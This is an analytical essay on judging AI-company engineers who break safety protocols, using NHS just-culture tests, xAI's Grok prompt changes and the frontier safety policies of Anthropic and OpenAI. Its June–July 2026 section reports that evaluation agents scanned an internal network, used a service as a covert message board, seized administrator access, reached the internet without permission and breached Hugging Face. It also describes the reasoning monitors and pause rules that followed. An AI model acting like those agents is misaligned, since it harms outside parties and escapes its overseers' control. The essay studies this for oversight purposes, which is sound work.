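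One person can have different states of mind about different harms. The researcher who falsified the record knew it would deceive the executives. She may have been only reckless about a break-in that criminals carried out with the model months later, or she may have believed the failed result was a fluke. So the manager needs to say which harm he means before he chooses a label.

The same release can be reckless or negligent, depending on whether the engineer was aware of the risk. If the warning was the fortieth message in a channel she had muted, the manager can't assume she read it. An overlooked step may not even be negligent, since careful people also have lapses.

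NHS England's 2018 question would cover the saboteur but probably not the researcher, who wanted a launch and did not intend to injure anyone. The wider 2025 question would also cover the engineer who dismissed the warning, but neither covers ordinary negligence.

Managers have to infer a person's state of mind from what they wrote and did. Evidence from before the outcome is the most useful. An engineer who prepared a way to reverse the release and stayed up to watch for problems probably did not want it to cause harm, though her precautions may suggest she knew it was risky. Switching off the logs before a release is stronger evidence of bad intent than lying about the release the next day, because frightened people also lie about innocent errors. A grudge against the company is weak evidence, since most employees with grudges never sabotage anything.

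### When to involve the police or a regulator

If the test finds "any suggestion" of deliberate harm, NHS England tells managers to follow their organisation's guidance, which may mean contacting a professional regulator or the police. This low standard of evidence is enough to refer a case to someone with more power to investigate, but a company would need much better evidence to impose a sanction.

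An AI company should normally go to the police if it suspects sabotage, the theft of a model or a deliberate break-in. The police can obtain evidence from personal accounts and devices that the company has no right to search. Managers should stop questioning the suspect until they have legal advice, because a clumsy interview could damage a prosecution. A lawyer should also review any falsified evaluation record, since it may amount to fraud if the company showed it to customers, investors or a government. The company will more often handle a reckless release itself, unless the release contributed to a serious injury or broke a specific law.

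Regulators of AI companies mostly supervise the companies rather than their engineers. California's SB 53, for example, requires the companies it covers to report critical safety incidents to the state, whether or not an employee meant any harm.

The Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance regards immediate suspension as probably unavoidable if the evidence suggests deliberate harm. In other cases, it advises managers to consider suspension when the person's presence could endanger others or hamper the investigation. It considers media interest and sparing managers embarrassment poor reasons to suspend someone.

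### xAI's explanations of changes to Grok

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said publicly that people acting without approval had made two changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's question.

In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it "would help" (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change once people pointed it out.

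Babuschkin also said that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted, however, that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said that instruction was meant to keep Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident.

According to Babuschkin, the employee intended to make the change but not to cause harm. Babuschkin did not say whether xAI had a rule requiring approval at the time, so it is unclear whether the employee knowingly broke one. It is also unclear whom the employee wanted to help. The change could have come from someone who thought Grok was relying on bad sources or from someone who wanted to please Musk.

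The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or video games. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies and circumvented its review process for prompts.

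xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures make sense whatever the person intended, since they would hinder a saboteur and a well-meaning employee alike.

The company revealed much less about the person. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* notes that xAI strongly implied an insider was responsible but didn't plainly say so. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but the only source it quotes for the phrase is a reply generated by Grok, which is not evidence of what xAI's investigators found. CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or dismissed the person and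 had no answer when it published the article.

The person evidently meant to change the prompt. They probably also knew that they were avoiding review, though "circumvented" could mean either that they defeated a security check or that they took a shortcut the whole team used. It is less clear whether they intended the result. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday (2025) that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than planned. If she is right, the person wanted Grok to give a political message, but not to people asking about baseball. xAI did not say whether the person acted alone or at someone's request.

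When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, xAI blamed a code update, though somebody presumably wrote and released it. The update was live for 16 hours and reactivated outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A company can describe similar failures as one employee's act or as a technical fault, so outsiders can't infer much about intent from its wording.

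The July incident also exposed a weakness in the measures xAI had promised in May. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that one of the instructions xAI blamed for the incident was missing from the prompts it had published. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process was inadequate.

### Illness, substances and exhaustion

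xAI gave the time of the May change but not how long the person had been awake. A manager applying the incapacity test would want to know. Besides asking about ill health and substance abuse, the Incident Decision Tree had managers ask whether the person had a known medical condition and had taken an unacceptable risk by working with it.

The Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance advises managers to focus on the person's state at the time of the incident, because almost anyone will seem distressed after a serious incident. A manager might learn that the engineer had just returned from sick leave, was taking new medication or had told colleagues she felt unwell. Its guide treats severe stress as ill health. Managers are not doctors, so they should ask an occupational health specialist whether a condition could have affected her work.

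Neither the old tree nor NHS England's current tool includes a question about exhaustion. The Alexandria guide mentions tiredness only as a possible mitigating circumstance, alongside short-staffing and bullying. An AI company whose engineers work through the night before a launch should ask when the engineer who departed from the protocol last slept, how long she had been working, and whether anyone could have taken over.

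Long hours without sleep can impair people as much as alcohol does. *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments in cognitive and motor performance* (Williamson and Feyer, 2000) compared the two in 39 people from the transport industry and the army. Each participant stayed awake for 28 hours and, on a separate occasion, drank measured doses of alcohol. After 17 to 19 hours without sleep, their performance on some tests was as bad as, or worse than, it was at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in Australia. Their responses were up to 50% slower on some tests. After longer without sleep, they performed as badly as they did at 0.1%.

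Seventeen hours is not an extreme day. Someone who gets up at 6 a.m. reaches it at 11 p.m.

The effect depended heavily on the task, as Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000) show in *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, a longer report on what appears to be the same experiment. In one tedious test, participants watched a clock-like display for occasional signals. They detected an average of 12 signals at about 7 p.m. but only 7 at about 3:45 a.m., and their false alarms rose from 1.3 to 4.2. But their scores on a test of logical reasoning hardly changed. By analogy, an exhausted engineer might still be able to follow an argument about a model's safety but miss an alert on her screen.

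A manager can't conclude from a timesheet that a particular engineer was impaired. In an experiment comparing sleep loss with alcohol, only about 40% of participants deteriorated on some measures to the level they had shown at 0.05% alcohol. The experiment also can't fully separate the effects of sleep loss from those of the time of day, because participants had been awake longest in the early morning, when people are least alert.

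*Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) compared 22 computer science students who had slept normally with 15 who had stayed awake all night on a 90-minute programming task. The sleepless students' programs passed 14% of the checks on average, against 29% for the rested group. The sleepless students also wrote each test before the code, as instructed, about 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the rested group. This second difference would matter more for safety protocols, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The students also chose their own groups and were novices, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

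### Whether the person could have stepped back

An engineer who drank at a launch party and then changed a live system was impaired, but she knew she had been drinking and could have waited until morning. Her impairment helps to explain her error but doesn't excuse her decision to work. An engineer who became drowsy from new allergy tablets, with no warning on the packet, had no reason to stay away from work. The Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance suggests considering whether the person was aware of the condition, understood what it could lead to, and took proper precautions.

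Tired people are partly aware of how impaired they are. In a driving simulator experiment, *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, participants who felt more impaired tended to drive worse. After drinking coffee, however, the sleep-deprived participants felt less impaired but drove even worse. Lack of sleep also makes people worse at perceiving risk, according to the review *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults*. A tired engineer who has been drinking coffee may therefore sincerely tell her manager that she is fine, so a rested colleague is better placed to decide whether she should continue.

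Even an engineer who knows she is exhausted may have no real way to stop. Suppose she got up at 6 a.m., the company scheduled a launch for 2 a.m., and the colleague who should have relieved her was off sick. She asked for a replacement, and the director told her to manage. At 2:30 she silenced a genuine alert. She had been awake for more than 20 hours because of the company's rota, and a written warning would not make the next engineer on that rota less tired. The manager should look at who set the launch time, what they knew about the staff's hours and why there was no spare engineer. The Alexandria guide gives a similar example of a system failure, in which fixed staffing levels are adequate until more people than usual are ill.

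The answer would be different if the company had arranged a replacement and the engineer had sent him home because she wanted to run the launch herself. It would be different again if she had spent the previous night playing video games, knowing she had a long shift ahead. Many real cases fall in between. An engineer may volunteer for a second shift because everyone on her team does and the last person who refused was passed over for promotion.

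Exhaustion also explains some acts better than others. Missing an alert is an expected kind of failure after 20 hours awake. Tiredness is a much less plausible explanation for changing a failed evaluation result to a pass, editing the chart to match and telling three colleagues the same false story. In another of the Alexandria guide's exercises, a paediatrician slapped a three-year-old during an appointment. He blamed his fear that the child would bite him, worry about his son's exams, and tiredness and stress from seeing a colleague's patients as well as his own. His hospital should look at his workload, but the slap was still unacceptable.

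### Why ask questions that seldom settle a case?

One might object that these tests waste time. The Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance itself holds that the overwhelming majority of incidents involve neither malice nor incompetence. Most developers who depart from a safety protocol will probably be sober, reasonably healthy and well-meaning, and the manager will still have to decide what to do about them.

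The tests are worthwhile because mishandling the rare cases can do serious harm. If a company mistakes sabotage for a lack of staff training, the saboteur keeps access to its models. If it treats an episode of severe depression as misconduct, it may dismiss someone who needed treatment and sick leave, and her colleagues will learn to hide their illnesses. A manager can usually avoid both errors by checking for evidence of malice or impairment and moving on if there is none.

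An interview that opens with questions about malice will put an innocent engineer on the defensive, which is one reason to prefer NHS England's current order, with the substitution test first. But if there are signs of sabotage in the logs, the company should withdraw the person's access immediately, without waiting for the interview.

The engineer who released her model six hours early might easily pass both tests, because she was well rested and sober and meant no harm. The manager can then rule out referring her to the police or the occupational health doctor, but he still doesn't know whether she knowingly broke a workable rule.

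## Testing for foresight: whether a workable rule was knowingly broken

The foresight test is whether the engineer who released her model six hours early had a usable rule and chose not to follow it. Her manager can draw six questions from Reason's flow chart and the hospital tools based on it, though their wording differs.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did a protocol or an accepted practice cover what she did? | She departed from nothing, and the company may need to write a rule. |
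| Could she find and understand the rule, and was it correct? | Whoever wrote or published the rule has to fix it. |
| Was the rule workable, and did people routinely follow it? | The company should repair the rule, or the schedule that defeats it. |
| Did she know the rule? | The manager should look at her training and at how the company announces changes. |
| Did she knowingly depart from it? | She made an error, and better tools will do more than a penalty to prevent the next one. |
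| Was the risk acceptable, given what she knew at the time? | The manager has a reason to consider a sanction. |

A "no" protects the engineer in every row except the last, where it counts against her. Under the 2018 guide from NHS England, a "no" to any of the foresight questions ended the process. The improvements that followed could still include her, so she might be retrained without being treated as culpable.

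NHS England's 2025 tool drops the question about knowing departure and relies on the one about recklessness. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose the engineer knew the rule, saw that the last six hours only repeated tests the model had already passed, and released it. She knowingly broke the rule, but she probably didn't believe she was taking a serious risk, so she wasn't reckless.

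That doesn't clear her under the 2025 tool. If she was well and had no significant mitigating circumstances, her employer could still choose anything from extra training to disciplinary action. Her knowledge of the rule is also still useful evidence, because someone who has read why a company requires an evaluation can't easily claim that she never considered the danger.

### Which rule applied that night

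The safety frameworks that AI companies publish mostly bind the company and give individual engineers few instructions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing its most advanced models before deployment and holding back any that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document has almost nothing on the evaluations. An engineer can't depart from a requirement to finish a particular test if no document names the test. To hold her accountable for skipping it, her manager needs to show that an internal release procedure named the test and covered the model in question.

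An investigator may find more than one document that could apply. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. An engineer who reads only the newer document could therefore miss a step the company expects of her.

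The documents also change quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Since September 2023, Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Five took effect between February and July 2026.

Most of these revisions would not affect an engineer's daily work, but some could. Until July, Anthropic's policy was to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, guarantees complete copies to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted one. An employee who emailed the full report to a colleague in June would have done nothing unusual, but the same email in August might disclose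 something the colleague was no longer supposed to see. Before the manager calls that a knowing departure, he should find out when the employee learned of the change. He can check this quickly if the company records who has read each new version.

### Words that leave room for judgement

Even an engineer who has the right document may not be able to tell what it requires. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than the models it has already analysed, but it gives no figure. If an update is slightly better at programming and much better at one kind of biology problem, two sensible people could disagree about whether it qualifies. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk is similarly hard to apply, because it depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat,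 compared with the tools available in 2021.

Companies have a decent reason for keeping their safety protocols flexible. Anthropic explains in its record of changes that tests fixed in advance may miss emerging risks, and that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. A numerical threshold would be easier to enforce against an individual, but might be worse at catching a new danger.

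The company can seldom prove that an engineer who read a word in the rule differently broke it knowingly. How she handled her doubt about its meaning matters more. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer who makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. If she asked the officer and ignored the answer, she knowingly broke the rule. If she wrote to a friend that she wouldn't ask because she knew what the officer would say, she is in nearly the same position. But if she classed the update as minor, as her manager had done with two similar ones, she made at most a mistake.

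### Tests that take longer than the schedule allows

A rule can be clear and still be impossible to follow. Suppose a rule requires a 78-hour evaluation before release, training ends at noon on Tuesday, and the company has promised customers the model at noon on Friday, 72 hours later. Whoever approved both the rule and the delivery date forced the engineer to choose between them.

Her manager still has to ask whether she could have moved the date. If a message to the director would have postponed the release until the evening, the protocol was workable and she has a weaker excuse. If the director had refused such a request the week before, the company had in effect told her which of its two instructions to obey. (When a whole team has got used to releasing early, the substitution test deals with the problem more directly.)

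OpenAI acknowledged the pressure in 2025, when it wrote that more frequent releases called for evaluations suited to a faster pace, with deeper checks from time to time. The other remedy is to release models later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. The company admits that its new requirements slow releases, and it cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back. Such delays help an engineer only if her own deadlines move too, because adding a review while keeping the old launch date makes the protocol less workable.

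### The requirements Anthropic missed in 2024

Anthropic has described this kind of failure in its own policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. After reviewing its compliance a year later, Anthropic disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had fallen short of the "full letter" of the policy in a small number of instances.

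Anthropic (2026) lists four on its page of policy updates:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading the policy required.
- Some of its evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
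- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

The first requirement, testing every three months, proved hard to work with. Anthropic found that it led teams to put the frequency of evaluations ahead of their quality, and extended the interval to six months. The second requirement was ambiguous. The fourth required a prediction that Anthropic said it could not make confidently with its techniques. A researcher who missed one of these requirements would have a good defense under the foresight test.

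The third case is different because the techniques were standard and leaving them out can make a model look safer than it is. A manager could reasonably ask a researcher whether she knew about the techniques and why she didn't use them. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low and began tracking such gaps. It did not attribute any of the four cases to an individual.

Anthropic concluded that all these instances posed minimal risk, but it was judging itself, and its list left out at least one complaint. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside commentary, points out that the company had promised a fuller list of the security measures it had implemented for the next level of danger once the research organisation RAND published a report, but that the list never appeared after the report came out. Still, Anthropic asked whether the rule behind each of its lapses had been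 clear and realistic, and changed the rule where it had not been. An employer should ask the same question when an employee misses a deadline.

Anthropic replaced the policy it fell short of in 2024 with a more flexible version that October, then completely rewrote it on 24 February 2026. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The policy also calls for a risk report every three to six months and a published list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

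For an individual developer, the most relevant change may be how Anthropic treats departures. The company must track and report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it described in a risk report. Staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, and about once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. A researcher who records that she left out a technique, and why, gives the company what it needs for its next report, and deleting that note would be worse than leaving out the technique.

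### The decision of 27 June 2026

Before OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, the company's on-call staff faced a harder decision. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious scanning inside the company's research network. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August, says the staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

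Anyone who judges that advice today already knows about the breach, so hindsight bias is a serious danger. The staff knew that the alert reflected real activity and came from a test of hacking ability, where some hacking was to be expected. They also knew that the agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board and as a way to move through the network, which was a reason for concern whatever happened afterwards.

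The on-call staff did not know about Hugging Face, because nothing had happened there yet. Responders did not find evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service until 5 July, after it had failed. The agents had gained that control on 26 June, so a more thorough search on the 27th might have found it, but OpenAI does not report that the on-call staff saw any sign of it.

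It is less clear whether they knew about an earlier warning. About a month before, an internal team had noticed the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both emphasize this, but they rely on OpenAI's report and don't independently confirm it. The Next Web's headline also goes further than OpenAI, which wrote only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Neither OpenAI nor the articles establish whether anyone had passed the May warning to the people on call in June.

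On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the message board existed, although on-call staff had traced it more than a week earlier. OpenAI then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, when it already knew that agents had taken over the service. Stopping one run on 27 June therefore might not have prevented the breach. It might have led responders to the problem sooner, or OpenAI might have made some repairs and restarted the tests.

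The first question in the foresight test is whether a rule required the staff to stop the run. OpenAI had an AI safety incident response plan, but in August the company was still developing the triggers for escalating this kind of behaviour and clarifying who could decide to pause an activity. The public record contains no rule that the staff broke. If no such rule existed, the matter would have ended there under NHS England's 2018 guide. Under the 2025 tool, managers would return to reviewing the system unless they still suspected recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

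A finding of recklessness would need evidence that the staff recognised a serious risk and disregarded it, such as a message in which someone wrote that the agents might get out but the team needed its results by Monday. No such evidence is public, and the staff had investigated the alert. Their advice does look too relaxed, since they arguably didn't need a rule to see that agents moving around the network was dangerous, and pausing a test usually takes only time and money. But on these facts, a sanction would punish them for lacking a rule that their company had not yet written.

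### The same advice under the new rule

OpenAI has since written such a rule. It now uses automated monitors to examine its models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Paged staff can also end the experiment themselves.

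In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run that triggers such an alert can continue only if staff show that nothing is wrong. The June staff had found that something was wrong, because they traced the alert to real agents doing things that nobody had planned. If a team made a similar finding today after an alert covered by the rule and still advised continuing, it would be departing from the protocol.

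The manager would then ask whether they had read the rule, whether they had a working way to stop the run, and whether other teams paused when the half-hour was up. If so, and they watched the deadline pass but let the run continue because someone wanted the results by morning, they knowingly broke a workable rule. They would also struggle to deny noticing a risk, since they had received an alert about it. That could justify a sanction even if no harm followed. A responder who misread the time zone on the alert and thought she had another hour would instead have made an error.

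The rule may not cover an identical alert, because OpenAI states it for the monitors that read its models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a separate security tool. The company says the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity and received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment. This evidence concerns events in July, so it doesn't establish how the monitors would have responded to the scanning on 27 June.

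A responder might also dispute the word "false", arguing that an alert about hacking is false if the model is taking a hacking test. OpenAI said in August that it was developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. A responder could make the argument in good faith until staff have that list, after which it will be hard to make about anything resembling the June activity.

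Staff also have to be able to meet the deadline. On 19 July, before the rule existed, responders took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the evaluation. In September, Business Today reports, the new system flagged within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is encouraging, but it is one incident and the account comes from OpenAI. The rule will be harder to follow if the monitors raise several false alarms a night and every pause delays an expensive training run. If managers complain about the pauses, staff may begin to call doubtful alerts false, and the rule will no longer be in routine use.

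### When breaking the rule is safer

Sometimes a developer breaks a rule because following it would be more dangerous. American aviation regulations let a pilot deviate from the flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires, and the regulator can ask for a written report afterwards. The NHS tools have no separate question about such cases. A manager using them would have to treat the danger as a mitigating circumstance, which is too weak, because the person may have been right to break the rule.

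Suppose an engineer finds at 2 a.m. that the public model is disclosing customers' private messages. A newer model fixes the leak, and she releases it even though its evaluation has six hours left.

Her excuse depends first on what else she could have done. If she could have taken the public model offline, or restored last month's version, which had passed its evaluation, she didn't need to release an untested one. Many such excuses at AI companies will fail for this reason, because an engineer can usually switch a model off. But the excuse may hold if a hospital's emergency department is relying on the model and has no backup, because an outage could hurt people too.

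She should also have tried to reach someone who could authorise an exception. Two unanswered calls to the safety lead would support her account, while deciding not to wake him would weaken it. Her response should have gone no further than the danger required. If the leak threatened only one group of customers, she had no reason to give the new model to everyone. She could have kept the evaluation running and prepared to reverse the release if it found a problem.

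Finally, she should have told her manager straight away. A person who believes she broke a rule for a good reason has little cause to hide it, and the company can't check the new model's behaviour or fix the rule if it doesn't know. The emergency would not excuse altering the release log to show a completed evaluation.

If she meets these conditions, the manager should clear her even if it turns out that the leak was a fault in the dashboard or that the new model is dangerous. The manager should judge her decision by the evidence she had at 2 a.m. If she caused the leak herself by disabling a privacy filter the previous afternoon, the manager should judge that act separately.

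She must also have departed from the protocol because of that danger. When Anthropic completed evaluations three days late in 2024, it defended the delay partly by saying that its teams used the extra time to improve the tests. That may well be true, and better tests three days late could be safer than poor ones on time. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the teams delayed in order to improve the tests or were already running late and made good use of the time. Only delaying in order to improve the tests would be a justified departure. There was also no emergency, so the teams could have asked for an extension beforehand.

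Developers might argue more broadly that delaying a careful company's model only helps its careless rivals. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when explaining why it no longer promises to meet its strictest safety recommendations regardless of what other companies do. It argues that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while others continued with weak protections. Whatever its merits as company policy, this argument can't excuse an engineer who skips the last six hours of an evaluation. She could say the same about any safety rule on any night, and she has no special knowledge of what rivals will do. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

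Departures from protocol that err toward caution are much easier to excuse. Suppose a junior responder had stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June without authority. She might have wasted a few days of computing and annoyed the research team, but they could have restarted the run.

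## Testing by substitution: what comparable professionals would have done

The manager may conclude that the engineer knew the evaluation rule and could have followed it, but released the model six hours early. He still needs the substitution test to judge whether her colleagues would have waited.

Neil Johnston proposed the test in 1995, in an article for the aviation magazine *Flight Deck* on whether blame and punishment have a role in managing risk. Reason adopted it two years later. In Johnston's version, the manager imagines a comparable colleague in the person's place and asks whether that colleague would probably have behaved differently, given how events looked to the people involved at the time. Johnston thought that if the answer is probably not, blame would serve only "to obscure systemic deficiencies and to blame one of the victims".

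Reason suggested also asking peers whether they could be sure they would not have committed the same kind of act. This version is much easier to pass. Suppose release engineers pick the wrong server from a confusing menu once in every 200 releases. Each could truthfully say she would probably have picked the right one, so an engineer who slipped would fail Johnston's version. But none could be sure of it, so the same engineer would pass Reason's. Reason's version works for slips and lapses, which happen to everyone occasionally, but Johnston's is better for deliberate decisions, because few people can be certain what they would do under pressure and almost any decision could be excused under Reason's.

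### Why it matters what peers would have done

If a dozen engineers would all have released the model early, the cause is probably something they share, such as the schedule, the release tool or a habit. Dismissing one of them leaves that cause in place, so her replacement will probably do the same. *Punishing People or Learning*, an essay on human error in aviation, explains that organisations supply people with tools, training and teammates but also put them under time and economic pressure, and that what people do makes sense in those circumstances.

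The argument is weaker for habits than for slips. Nobody can deter a slip, but if engineers release models early because nobody has ever been punished for it, the lack of penalties is one of the shared causes, and punishing one engineer might change what the others do. The company can get most of that benefit more fairly by announcing that it will enforce the rule from now on. If it instead punishes her for something that managers tolerated in everyone else, it singles her out because she happened to be on shift that night.

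An engineer who fails the test isn't necessarily to blame either. Reason's example is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. He would have failed the test, because a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. But he was hardworking and keen to do well, was largely self-taught, and had not been adequately supervised. The official inquiry found that the underlying problems lay in the system.

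This is why the NHS England tool follows the main question with others about training, background and supervision. If managers find a gap, or don't know whether there was one, they talk to the person's supervisor or education lead and normally return to reviewing the system. The question about background covers cultural differences and differences in training between organisations or countries. xAI would have done well to ask it about the former OpenAI employee who changed Grok's instructions in February 2025. Someone at xAI should have known what the company had taught that employee about changing prompts.

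### Running a peer panel

Managers often answer the substitution question by imagining what a comparable professional would have done, which is risky because people disagree about such cases. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, participants' judgements matched the researchers' classification only about half the time. The Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance suggests taking advice about acceptable practice, and a company can go further by asking a panel of peers.

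Doctors have tried this in a real lawsuit. *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey about a 35-year-old woman who went into hospital with severe abdominal pain and died of a perforated ulcer. Her family's side was suing an internist from a small community. Two physicians condensed her records into a summary that stopped a few hours before her death. The researchers randomly picked 20 doctors from a list of 234 who practised in similar Iowa communities and offered each $50. Eighteen replied, as did all 16 academic physicians the researchers approached.

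The doctors first read only the admission notes and wrote down their diagnosis and the tests they would order. They then read about the rest of her stay and rated the care. All 18 community doctors would have ordered a scan and consulted a surgeon on admission. The internist had done neither, and 16 of the 18 rated the care below standard, as did all the academics. One flaw in the method was that the doctors could guess something had gone wrong, because they knew the case was real and part of an effort to improve the malpractice system.

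An AI company could copy most of this design. It should choose peers who do the engineer's job, have roughly her experience and would have had the same information that night. A researcher who had heard over lunch that the last six hours contained a new kind of test would not qualify. But the company would be matching too closely if it also selected people for their willingness to cut corners, because they would agree with her by definition. Reason had in mind a colleague who was equally competent and well motivated.

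The peers' file should stop before the release, like the one for the inquiry's reviewers. It should include whatever encouraged her to go ahead, such as a green tick beside the unfinished test or a message from the director about waiting customers, as well as anything that should have made her hesitate. An open question such as "What would you do next?" works best, because "Would you have released the model before its evaluation finished?" gives away the right answer.

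Each peer should reply alone, in writing, before any of them discuss the case. If they talk first, all 12 may repeat one confident person's opinion. They should also describe their own conduct instead of guessing at other people's. Graber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 64% of community physicians with unorthodox views about practice believed those views were mainstream.

A second question for the peers is whether an early release would have been acceptable. If most of them would have released the model early but think it would have been wrong, the team has a bad habit and knows it. If most would have released it early and think that acceptable, either the rule is too strict or the team has stopped noticing a danger.

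A panel of peers can't settle disputed facts. If the engineer says the director told her on the phone to go ahead, and the director denies it, the company has to investigate the call. In the meantime, it can ask the panel members what they would have done with and without such a call.

### What 12 answers can show

Suppose the company asks 12 peers, and 9 say they would have released the model early. The share in the panel is 75%, but a different 12 might have given a different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a range. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples, and its limits are

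(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share who said yes, n is the number of people asked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 12, the middle of the range is about 0.69 and the limits lie about 0.22 on either side of it, so the interval runs from 47% to 91%. If the company repeated the exercise many times with new random panels, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

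| Peers who would have done the same | Share of the panel | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 8% | 1% to 35% |
| 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 55% to 95% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 54 of 72 | 75% | 64% to 84% |

If nine of the 12 would have acted as she did, the interval still just includes the possibility that most engineers would have waited, and it takes 10 to exclude it. If only one would have acted as she did, she was probably unusual, though as many as a third of her peers might still have done the same. A panel of 12 can therefore distinguish a common act from a rare one, but not an act that 60% of engineers would commit from one that 80% would. Graber and colleagues accepted similar uncertainty, calculating that their result should be within 25 percentage points of the true figure.

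These intervals assume that the company drew its panel at random from a much larger group, but many teams are too small for that. A company with a small team should ask everyone who wasn't involved. If the engineer has 15 colleagues in the same role, and 9 of the 12 who answer would have released the model, then between 9 and 12 of the 15 would have, or 60% to 80%, depending on the three who didn't answer.

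No version of the test specifies what share of peers has to agree, though Johnston's wording implies more than half. Treating 50% as a strict line between guilt and innocence would be a mistake, because an act that nearly half of a competent team would have committed still has a shared cause worth finding.

### Why people's forecasts flatter them

The interval only covers luck in who gets asked. It doesn't cover peers who are wrong about themselves, and people often are.

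*To defy or not to defy*, by Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, describes an experiment in which the experimenter made an unethical request of 149 participants. About 77% complied, 14% refused, and the rest reported the misconduct. Few people would expect to comply. Neuroscience News describes research on how people think they would behave in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed participants to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Most people underestimated how far they would go, and telling them about the experiment did not significantly raise their predictions for themselves.

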